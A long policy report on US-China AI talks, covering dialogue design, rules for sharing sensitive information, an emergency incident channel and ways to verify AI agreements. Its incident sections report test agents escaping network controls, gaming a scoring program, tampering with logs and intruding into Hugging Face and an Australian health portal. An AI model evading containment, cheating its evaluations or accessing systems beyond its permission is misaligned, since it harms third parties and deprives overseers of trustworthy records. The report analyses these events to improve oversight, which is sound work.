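Bessent came to the subject only partly through trade. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports that he became alarmed about Mythos after meeting the heads of large American banks, and then advised the government to review new models before release. The president also listens to him, which matters more to Beijing than technical knowledge. In 2015, a senior envoy secured the cyber agreement that years of expert talks had failed to produce, though a good engineer might have asked how to verify that its promise was being kept.

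China had a candidate with authority over both politics and technology. The Korea Times reports that Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang, the seventh-ranking official in the Communist Party, who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Bessent's counterpart by protocol is He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in New York. The same report also names Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, as possible participants.

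A sensible arrangement would leave Bessent and He in charge of what their governments can promise, and have Kratsios and Yin oversee the technical group that Xiao wants to meet regularly. The US government's testing center could supply American members. China had no official national equivalent when RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) appeared that January, but RAND argued that Americans could work with individual Chinese institutions that did similar work. Several such institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association the following month.

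### How unofficial talks reach officials

Officials rarely have time to work through a technical problem with foreign experts. Edelman says they cannot spend their days on "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies", and that unofficial groups can do this work for them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's AI center, told DefenseScoop (2024) that unofficial talks allow candor that official ones might not. He was about to attend an unofficial US–China meeting on AI in Thailand, in the same month as the Geneva talks.

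Some groups write for governments directly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which came out of a dialogue on the digital economy, addressed recommendations to both governments. Other people carry messages. Before the September talks, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial AI dialogue, sounded out Chinese counterparts about American proposals, according to a source quoted by The Korea Times. This is the clearest reported link between official and unofficial talks, but the ideas came from the government, so it does not show that an unofficial group changed what officials wanted.

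It is also unclear whether the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped Beijing accept the wording when Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024. The dialogue's members had been discussing AI and national security for five years by then, but the United States had adopted a policy of human control for its own nuclear forces in 2022, and officials from the two countries had since met in Geneva.

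Only a draft that officials had copied, or testimony from the people who negotiated the statement, could settle the question. Officials who value deniability have little reason to provide either. Organizers also tend to invite people with good government contacts, so when participants agree, their governments may already have been close to agreeing. Counting the dialogues would not help, because governments can ignore any number of them.

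Some historical evidence supports keeping experts in contact anyway. RAND argues that earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped Washington share its locks for nuclear weapons, and that a lack of contact later hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. But the Soviet Union may have been more willing to cooperate in the first place, and the contacts may have been a result of that.

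The contacts will not last if they damage careers. Xiao wants researchers to be able to meet without fearing that they will have trouble traveling afterwards or harm the companies they represent. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse participants of dealing with an adversary. They also recommend making clear how little influence each participant has, so that nobody feels betrayed when someone's employer or government does the opposite of what that person advised.

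### What a conversation can give away

A dialogue about safety is also a chance to collect intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who says that talks show where China is going with AI. She adds that without them the United States could not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chinese officials who read this would have good reason to say less in the talks.

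Some Americans have the same fear. Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?* quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who thinks talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

*Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, distinguishes two ways a discussion can do harm. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build systems with more dangerous abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how capable a country's or developer's systems already are. A discussion can cause either harm without the other, for example by explaining a training method (proliferation) or sharing a test result (disclosure).

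RAND gives further reasons to worry that safety work could help a rival. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it follow whatever values those people hold, including the Communist Party's. A test of whether a model can help hackers can also serve as training material for hacking. Even an improvement that only makes AI safer may lead a country to use it in more dangerous settings. American officials declined to share locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

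Taken together, these arguments suggest the following rules:

| Topic | What it could give away | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, company safety policies, red lines | Little that is not already public | Discuss freely |
| Systems for reporting incidents | Little, unless someone describes a real case | Share the rules, not the case files |
| Ways that misuse could happen | A plan, if the account becomes specific | Keep to general terms, especially in biology |
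| Test results for unreleased models | How capable a developer's systems are | Withhold |
| Test questions and ways around refusals | Dangerous methods and training material | Withhold |
| Methods that make models obey | A better product or weapon | Use published research only |

IAPS and RAND disagree about whether participants should discuss technical topics. IAPS would allow them to share details of tests for abilities that help a model evade oversight, along with some safety methods that do little to make models more capable. RAND thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters. Neither measured what any real dialogue had leaked, so both are reasoning about what someone could do with the information. RAND also considers only American secrets, although Chinese developers now have secrets too.

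Computer security and virology handle dangerous knowledge differently. An engineer who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it, often 90 days. Virologists cannot do the same, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a virus that quickly. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave the methods out of their papers. Officials considered giving the details only to selected scientists but found no workable way to do it. The board relented after the teams revised the papers, and journals published both in 2012.

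A prompt that makes a model give dangerous answers can resemble either case. If the developer runs the model itself, it can block the prompt within days, much as a software maker repairs a flaw. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the old copies, and other people will keep running them. Users can also remove a model's refusals with a little extra training. In that case the prompt is like the flu methods, because it never becomes safe to publish. Chinese companies publish most of their models, so a private warning to a Chinese developer may improve its next model but will often come too late for the current one.

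### A sample meeting on biological misuse

Biological misuse would be a good topic for a first technical meeting, because it did well in Kimmel's poll and developers lose little when their models refuse to help with it. Each government could send eight people to Singapore for two days. Guest and colleagues recommend Singapore or Switzerland, which both have fairly good relations with the United States and China.

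| Member of each delegation | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|
| A chair who reports to Bessent or He | Can take a proposal to someone with authority |
| An official from a body that tests models | Can explain what the tests measure |
| An official responsible for laboratory safety | Knows which dangers existing rules already cover |
| Two safety engineers from competing developers | Know how models behave, and can correct each other's commercial bias |
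| A biologist from a laboratory that neither government has accused | Can recognize a dangerous answer without having to defend an employer |
| A manager from a DNA-synthesis company | Sees orders before a design becomes physical material |
| An information officer | Can stop a discussion that becomes too specific |

At least one of the Chinese engineers should come from a company that publishes its model weights, because such a company faces different problems from one that runs its own models. Trade and export-control officials should not attend. The governments would have to discuss China's complaints about chips elsewhere, or the Chinese delegation would probably raise them in Singapore.

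Both delegations would agree in advance to an information rule with six parts:

1. Participants may explain what they test for, who does the testing and which results would stop a release. The two countries do not yet know whether their tests measure the same thing.
2. Nobody shares test questions, dangerous answers, prompts that defeat a refusal, or specialist biological data used in training. Singer would set similar limits, and this material could help a weapon maker.
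3. Nobody discusses the results of unreleased models, which would reveal how capable they are.
4. Each side answers the same written questions and hands over its answers at the same time. This prevents either side from collecting information and giving nothing back. It also respects a condition set by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who says in aisafetychina that exchanges must be mutual and that China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".
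5. Either information officer may end a discussion without giving a reason, because the reason could show what is sensitive.
6. Anyone who knows of a flaw in the other side's models tells the developer privately, outside the meeting. Only the developer can fix it, and nobody else needs the details.

Biologists who know the Tianjin guidelines should find most of this familiar. Members should also be free to report what they heard, as long as they do not name the speaker.

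A serious drawback of this rule is that it withholds the test results that might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. The governments could get around this by testing a model whose weights are already public. Each side would use its own secret questions and report only whether the model gave no useful help, some help or a great deal. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges of this sort, which reveal nothing sensitive.

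Some evidence suggests that the results would be comparable. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. The delegations should keep their findings confidential, since a terrorist could use a public ranking to choose which model to download. If the delegations reached different conclusions about the same model, they would learn that their tests differed before either government had to rely on the other's results.

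## Setting up a channel for AI incidents when the culprit is unclear

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is for emergencies. A government whose hospitals have just lost their computers, for example, wants an explanation that day. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, worries about AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He does not see how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. That assurance has to come early, often before anyone knows what happened.

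### What the governments have published

Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The summit announcement came five days later, but Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, wrote on 3 October as if the US had yet to make the proposal. The presidents had apparently agreed to a channel before their officials agreed on how it would work.

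In November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. There was still no definition of an incident, and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. If criminals in a third country attack an American hospital with a Chinese model they have downloaded, it is unclear whether Beijing should report the attack as an incident involving its own models.

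The Shenzhen summit seems to have settled none of this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced there appeared in no written statement. The two governments plan a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI agent that accidentally entered a military network could fall under either arrangement.

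In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by IAPS, Godek and Elmgren offer a more complete design. Their dialogue would agree on definitions, exchange routine information about risks, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren think such arrangements can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime agreement is a good model for definitions and reviews, but it was never a way to send urgent messages, so evidence on urgent communication has to come from elsewhere.

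### Why earlier channels worked or failed

Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried the Defense Telephone Link during the February 2023 balloon dispute. China's defense ministry said a few days later that shooting down the balloon had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. Taking the call would also have meant listening to complaints about a balloon that Beijing insisted was a stray weather craft. Perhaps no officer had the authority to answer without a political decision. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, had said in 2021 that American calls on such hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room.

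A call in October 2020 went better. American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack around the time of the US election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Li took the call because he had good reason to want the information, as Kosygin did in 1967. In 2023, by contrast, the government making the call was accusing the other of wrongdoing. A channel will probably work better for warnings than for accusations, and this should hold for AI too, as long as the government whose company caused the incident makes the first contact.

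The hotline from the 2015 cyber agreement was only for problems with requests for help. It opened in August 2016, eleven months after the presidents announced it, and neither government has publicly described an emergency that it helped to settle. It connected ministries that fight crime, but Washington blamed the worst intrusions on the Chinese army and intelligence services, so an American official calling about one of those intrusions would have been asking Chinese police to investigate their own state.

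A reply might not have helped. In December 2015, Xinhua reported that the theft of the US personnel files had turned out to be an ordinary crime, but American officials had no way to check this. When the ministerial dialogue lapsed after 2017, ministers also lost the meetings at which they could ask whether anyone was using the hotline.

Under the International Health Regulations, countries send their warnings to the World Health Organization (WHO) and not to a rival. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to disclose the SARS epidemic. Every country must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When something worrying happens, the country has 48 hours to assess it with four questions:

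- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to limits on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must report a few diseases regardless of the answers, including any new type of human influenza. When WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks the country about it, the country must acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

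WHO first learned of the Wuhan outbreak outside this procedure. On 31 December 2019 the city's health commission posted a notice about pneumonia cases, and WHO's office in China found it online. WHO asked for details on 1 January, and China supplied them on 3 January. Beijing says it reported promptly. Critics say it waited for WHO to ask and then held back the most useful facts. Chinese laboratories had the genome in the first days of January, but it became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without permission.

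Part of this dispute is about when the 24 hours began, because they run from the country's own assessment. The assessors may also have lacked information. Police in Wuhan were reprimanding doctors who had warned their colleagues, and local officials had little to gain from alarming Beijing.

China had used the same rules well in 2013, when it told WHO about three human cases of a new bird flu two days after its national laboratory confirmed them. New flu types are on the automatic list, so no official had to decide whether the event was serious enough to report. This supports automatic triggers, although live poultry was also an easier culprit to admit to.

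### Finding the culprit

All of these channels depend on what the sender knows, and investigators learn things in a different order in each field.

| Step | Cyber intrusion | Disease outbreak | Intrusion by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice it | The victim finds strange traffic or files | Doctors see an unusual cluster of patients | The victim finds strange traffic, or the developer finds it in its own records |
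| Identify the means | Analysts compare the code and servers with earlier intrusions | A laboratory sequences the pathogen | Investigators trace the traffic to a server, an account and a model |
| Trace the source | Mistakes, payments and working hours point to people | Interviews and genomes point to the earliest infections | Logs show who set the agent's task and what the task was |
| Assign responsibility | Intelligence shows who gave the orders | Scientists compare the virus with samples from animals and laboratories | Investigators compare the task with what the agent did |

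In cyber cases, attackers can forge the second and third steps. Hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that appeared to be North Korean. Kaspersky researchers found that someone had faked the resemblance, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers.

In an outbreak, a government can send a useful warning after the second step. Doctors abroad need the genome and the symptoms, and they can treat patients without knowing whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. The fourth step may never be finished, as with COVID-19.

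An AI incident is awkward to handle because the victim must first ask whether it was espionage, theft or an escape from a company's test (fourth row). Each calls for a different response, but the traffic could look the same in all three cases.

The agent's logs can often show whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack, and investigators of ordinary cyber incidents usually lack such evidence. The logs may contain the instructions a person gave, the steps the agent took and some of its written reasoning. If the agent was told to solve an exercise inside a sealed environment and left it, the intrusion was probably an accident. If it was told to steal the files, someone intended the intrusion. The logs are less useful for identifying that person, because a spy and a thief can both open an account under a false name, so investigators then have to rely on ordinary cyber attribution.

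This advantage belongs mainly to the developer. Its government benefits less, and only if it can demand the logs or the company volunteers them. The victim's government gets a summary from a foreign company, passed on by a foreign government, and has to decide whether to believe it. If the intruder used a downloaded open-weight model, the intruder may be the only one with any logs.

### What OpenAI's records showed

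The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of how much logs help. OpenAI was checking how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face.

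Two outside groups studied how the agents behaved: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarizes the findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole set of exercises. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. Nearly 700 of them took part in the break-in, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

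The agents were cheating on a test. Hugging Face could hardly have guessed this, because hundreds of coordinated intruders would have looked like a well-funded government operation.

OpenAI did not discover the attack from its logs in time either, because no person or program was checking them closely enough. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behavior to more than two months before the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging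 Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

The outside review shows how much a suspicious government might learn from logs after an incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days of work on OpenAI's premises. It reports that the company removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes. American investigators never had comparable access to the Chinese army's hackers.

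However, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), which left out May and June. If the victim had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have noticed that the company under suspicion chose the dates. They would also have asked how anyone could trust logs that the agents had tried to alter. So logs make attribution much easier for a developer that reads them and somewhat easier for its government, but they help the other government only if it has reason to trust them.

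### Six choices for the channel

Experts disagree about what should trigger a message. In interviews with VOA, Kyle Chan expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a lower threshold: an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Designers of domestic reporting systems face a similar choice about whether to include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both events that caused harm and events that could have as incidents.

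The experience of 2013 and 2020 favors a short list of incidents that each government must report automatically, with other cases left to its judgment. The list might include an agent entering a system in the other country without permission, and a model copying itself to an outside server. Minor cases could go into a monthly summary so that they don't overwhelm the channel. The duty to report should cover accidents and unexplained events. Neither government will report its own espionage, so nobody should treat silence as proof of innocence.

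Each end should have technical staff on duty at all hours, as the offices that handle disease alerts do. Triolo thinks these staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The White House cyber director would be an obvious person to oversee the American end, but KJZZ reports that Trump has just replaced that official after a series of technology outages. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that involves nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

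The duty officers also need a direct line to the people watching for attacks. Norway notified Russia weeks before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they realized their mistake.

Speed was the original reason for a hotline. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington used to hand its cables to a telegraph runner and hope he would not stop along the way. With AI, the slow part is finding out what happened, so a country could honestly meet a deadline that starts once the culprit is known and still give notice too late to be useful. A better rule would give each country 24 hours to notify the other from the moment a developer or agency has good reason to suspect that an AI system has crossed the border.

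A first message sent that early has to be short. It could state:

1. which systems in the other country may be affected, and when the activity began
2. whether it has stopped
3. whether the sending government ordered it
4. what the sender does not yet know
5. that the developer is preserving its records, with a digital fingerprint of them

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files. If anyone changes the files later, the code no longer matches. A matching code cannot show that the records were accurate when the developer made them, which matters if agents had already tampered with them. The message should leave out how the agent got in, unless the victim needs that information to fix the vulnerability.

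The two governments should agree beforehand on which of the recipient's questions deserve an answer. It seems fair for the recipient to ask whether the agent copied any data, where the data went, and which addresses the agent used, since the victim can search its own network for those addresses. A request for the model's weights or its other test results would turn the channel into a way of collecting intelligence. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A deadline for replies would be as easy to check as the 2015 promise to answer requests for help.

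The review afterwards takes longest. METR wants independent researchers to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether some part of their training caused the behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. A joint review could likewise produce a factual report in two weeks and explain the causes later. Godek and Elmgren's subgroups could run it. The victim's government should help decide which dates the investigators examine, and perhaps help choose one investigator from a third country.

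A review would also discourage false excuses. A government caught spying might claim that an AI agent had escaped from a test. Fewer governments would make that claim falsely if they then had to produce matching records of the test.

### Replaying the Medicare intrusion with a Chinese portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent opened files in non-public parts of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients. The company learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

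Suppose the portal belonged to China's health insurance agency, and its engineers found the traces on 16 July, four weeks after the intrusion. They would see someone on a foreign server reading government health files. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of important networks to report serious incidents within hours, so the security agencies could know about this one well before OpenAI did. The agencies would have the rest of the summer to investigate it as espionage and perhaps to accuse the United States publicly. When OpenAI came forward in September, its explanation would sound like a cover story even though it was true.

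OpenAI would also have had trouble knowing whom to tell. It does not offer its services in China, and its lawyers would probably want Washington's approval before it described a security failure to Beijing.

Several rules might have shortened the delay. The dates below assume that Washington forwards each message the day it receives it. Dates that depend on when in August OpenAI learned of the intrusion are shown as ranges.

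| Rule | When Beijing would hear | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the Australian case | 10 September | 84 |
| Report within 15 days of learning | 16 August to 15 September | 59 to 89 |
| Report within 24 hours of learning | 2 August to 1 September | 45 to 75 |
| Answer a foreign government's question within 72 hours | 19 July | 31 |
| Check internal tests every day, and report within 24 hours | 20 June | 2 |

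The 15-day limit comes from California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. It might not have produced a faster report than the one Canberra got. It probably would not have applied, because the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and its reports go to the state's emergency office. The incident would also have fallen below Chan's threshold of serious harm, though it would have met Triolo's threshold.

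A duty to report within 24 hours would have saved only 9 to 39 days, because OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for at least 44 days. If Beijing had asked about it, the company could have learned where to look. This works only if the victim notices the intrusion and Washington has the power to make every large developer search its logs for the address in question. Triolo says that before the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, both would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious ones. The replay suggests that those rules should also require companies to search their logs when asked.

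Daily checks would help most. The two-day figure is a best case, since one agent quietly reading files is harder to spot than hundreds attacking a company. But American regulators or the companies could adopt a rule now, without Beijing's agreement, that internal tests must have the same monitoring as public products.

### Whether a government would admit an accident

None of this helps if governments prefer to say nothing, and they often have. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992. Countries can also be penalized for reporting. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments began banning flights from the region within days.

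But silence has a price if the other side finds out and draws the wrong conclusion. Let C be the cost of admitting an accident, q the chance that the other government discovers it anyway, m the chance that it then mistakes the accident for an attack, and R the cost of its retaliation. Assume that a warning prevents the mistake, and that a government found out later suffers the embarrassment as well. Warning is then cheaper when

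C < q(C + mR), or C < qmR / (1 − q)

Suppose m is 0.2 and R is 10, values invented for illustration. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, a warning is worthwhile whenever C is below 2. That threshold rises to 18 at a 90 percent chance and falls to about 0.2 at 10 percent. A government that reasons this way will report the incidents its rival would have noticed and hide the others. The incidents a rival would notice are also the most likely to start a crisis, so the channel could still serve its main purpose.

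India and Pakistan had a similar incident in March 2022. India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan on 9 March. The two armies have a hotline, but India did not send an immediate warning. Pakistan announced the landing the next day, and on 11 March India admitted a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three officers but refused Pakistan's demand for a joint investigation. Pakistan did not retaliate. India admitted the accident only after Pakistan had exposed it, which fits the calculation, and the admission seems to have done India little harm.

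An AI accident may be easier to admit than a stray missile, because the government can blame a company. Washington would lose less face by reporting a mistake at OpenAI than one by its own air force. This is less true of a Chinese company that the public regards as a national champion, or of any developer working on a military contract. If both governments agreed in advance that a first message admits no legal fault, the company's lawyers would have one less reason to delay it.

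## Deciding what each side can promise and the other can check

A promise to report accidents works best when the other government would notice a missing report. Other promises about AI have similar limits, because each government can see only part of what the other does. Negotiators need to know which promises each side can check with the evidence available to it.

### Easy to sign, hard to check

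The table starts with the promise that is easiest to check.

| Promise | What the other government can check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centers | Whether the buildings exist, and roughly how much power they can use | Small or disguised sites; what the chips are doing |
| Notify the other side of incidents | Whether a message or reply came on time | Incidents that nobody else notices |
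| Share test results | Results for published models, by repeating the test | Whether a company tested the secret model it actually uses |
| Limit training | Whether a known site is running a large training job, given sensors or access | Training at hidden sites, or spread over many small ones |
| Follow a principle | Whether the government repeats it in public | Almost everything the government then does |

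Presidents can endorse a principle quickly because neither expects inspections. A limit on training needs verification, because if the United States capped its training runs and China secretly did not, the United States could lose its lead before it found out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for warning signs that are reliable and early enough to catch a violator before it gains a meaningful advantage.

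Test results rank in the middle because a developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model that both sides have downloaded. For secret models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined government.

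### Two statements on human control of weapons

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so each has a text to cite, but neither can check whether the other complies. Satellite photographs of missile silos cannot show whether the people ordering a launch weighed a computer's advice or just accepted it. The 2015 cyber promise had the same weakness because it depended on a thief's intent. Both governments probably abide by the nuclear statement anyway, because neither wants to hand that decision to a machine.

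The understanding that Bessent described after the November 2026 Shenzhen summit ranks lower still, because it appears in no written statement. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said the two sides had agreed that neither should begin a major military operation "without a human being involved".

The two governments would need to define "major" and "involved" before anyone could accuse either of breaking this promise. A strike by 50 drones might or might not count as major. An officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes is involved, but for only three seconds per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. He also said there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or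 escalate a war. Writing such scenarios together would show the two delegations which decisions their definitions had to cover.

The governments could then publish one agreed sentence, give each other the written orders that apply it, and promise to report any change to those orders. Each would know whether it had received a document, but would have to trust that the other's officers would obey the orders in a war.

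### What a frontier training run needs

A hacker can keep an intrusion tool on a laptop, and a biologist can grow bacteria in an ordinary room. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks, in a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

The chips also come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a handful of factories could count most new AI chips before they shipped. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors could count the chips made there only if the Chinese government let them in.

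The size of a training run is easy to work out. Suppose a developer wants to perform 5×10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. That is about 50 times the number of operations Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 35 percent of that because it spends time waiting for data and other chips.

Chips needed = 5×10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000) ≈ 184,000

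At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) for each chip and its supporting equipment, the run draws about 257 megawatts (MW).

These assumptions are realistic for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Its peak speed is just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 percent of that peak when training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The power figure varies more, as three real sites show. The last column assumes the whole site is used for the run, at 35 percent of its peak speed.

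| Site | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Electric power | Power per H100-equivalent | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,110,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW | 15 days |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 kW | 83 days |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 204 days |

All the site estimates come from Epoch AI. The computing figure for Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, appears in a Russian trade-press article, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). Its power figure is from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle one place higher, at 1,037 MW. The other rows use Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) and *AI data centers updates* (2026).

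At these sites' efficiencies, a 90-day run would draw between about 157 and 386 MW, so 257 MW is a fair middle value. The largest site can use four times that much. Nobody could hide such a load in an ordinary office building, but a very large data center could do the run alongside its ordinary work. Colossus 2 could finish the run in 15 days if it did nothing else, so inspectors who came once a month could miss it.

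The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A cluster of 184,000 H100s would have been the largest in the world until February 2025.

### Methods of checking and the secrets they expose

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. A verifier must confirm that a developer has described its declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known data centers are doing no undeclared work, and that no large data center is hidden. A rational cheater would target the weakest check, so if three checks each caught 90 percent of violations and the fourth caught 30 percent, the whole system would catch only about 30 percent.

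| Method | What it detects | What it could expose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centers | Their location and size | Outside groups already use it |
| Power meters | The rhythm of a large training run | When a developer trains, and at what scale | Promising in simulation |
| Chip registers | Chips missing from declared sites | Purchases, stocks and domestic production | Private estimates cover most chips |
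| Inspections | False chip counts and altered equipment | Site design, and code if inspectors read records | Could start as soon as governments agree |
| Devices in or beside chips | What the chips compute or send to one another | Models and data, if the device has a flaw | Partial versions, not yet secure against states |
| Checks of training records | False accounts of how a developer made a model | Model weights, data and code | Needs computers that both sides trust |
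| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Anything the staff know | Ready, but nobody knows how well it would work |

**Satellites** can detect data centers by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which researcher Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in his sample but missed the only four below that size. Sites of about 10 MW or more can use cooling towers or big water-cooled plants, which look odd on a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a bigger site, such as putting it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or building it inside a power plant.

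Satellite images also give only a rough measure of size. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000 and its power estimate from 184 MW to 170 MW. A government could not use such figures to accuse another of exceeding a limit by 5 percent. Epoch AI also relies on building permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. More of these public documents probably exist for American sites than for Chinese ones, so Beijing may be better able to catch violations in AI than it expected to be in cybersecurity.

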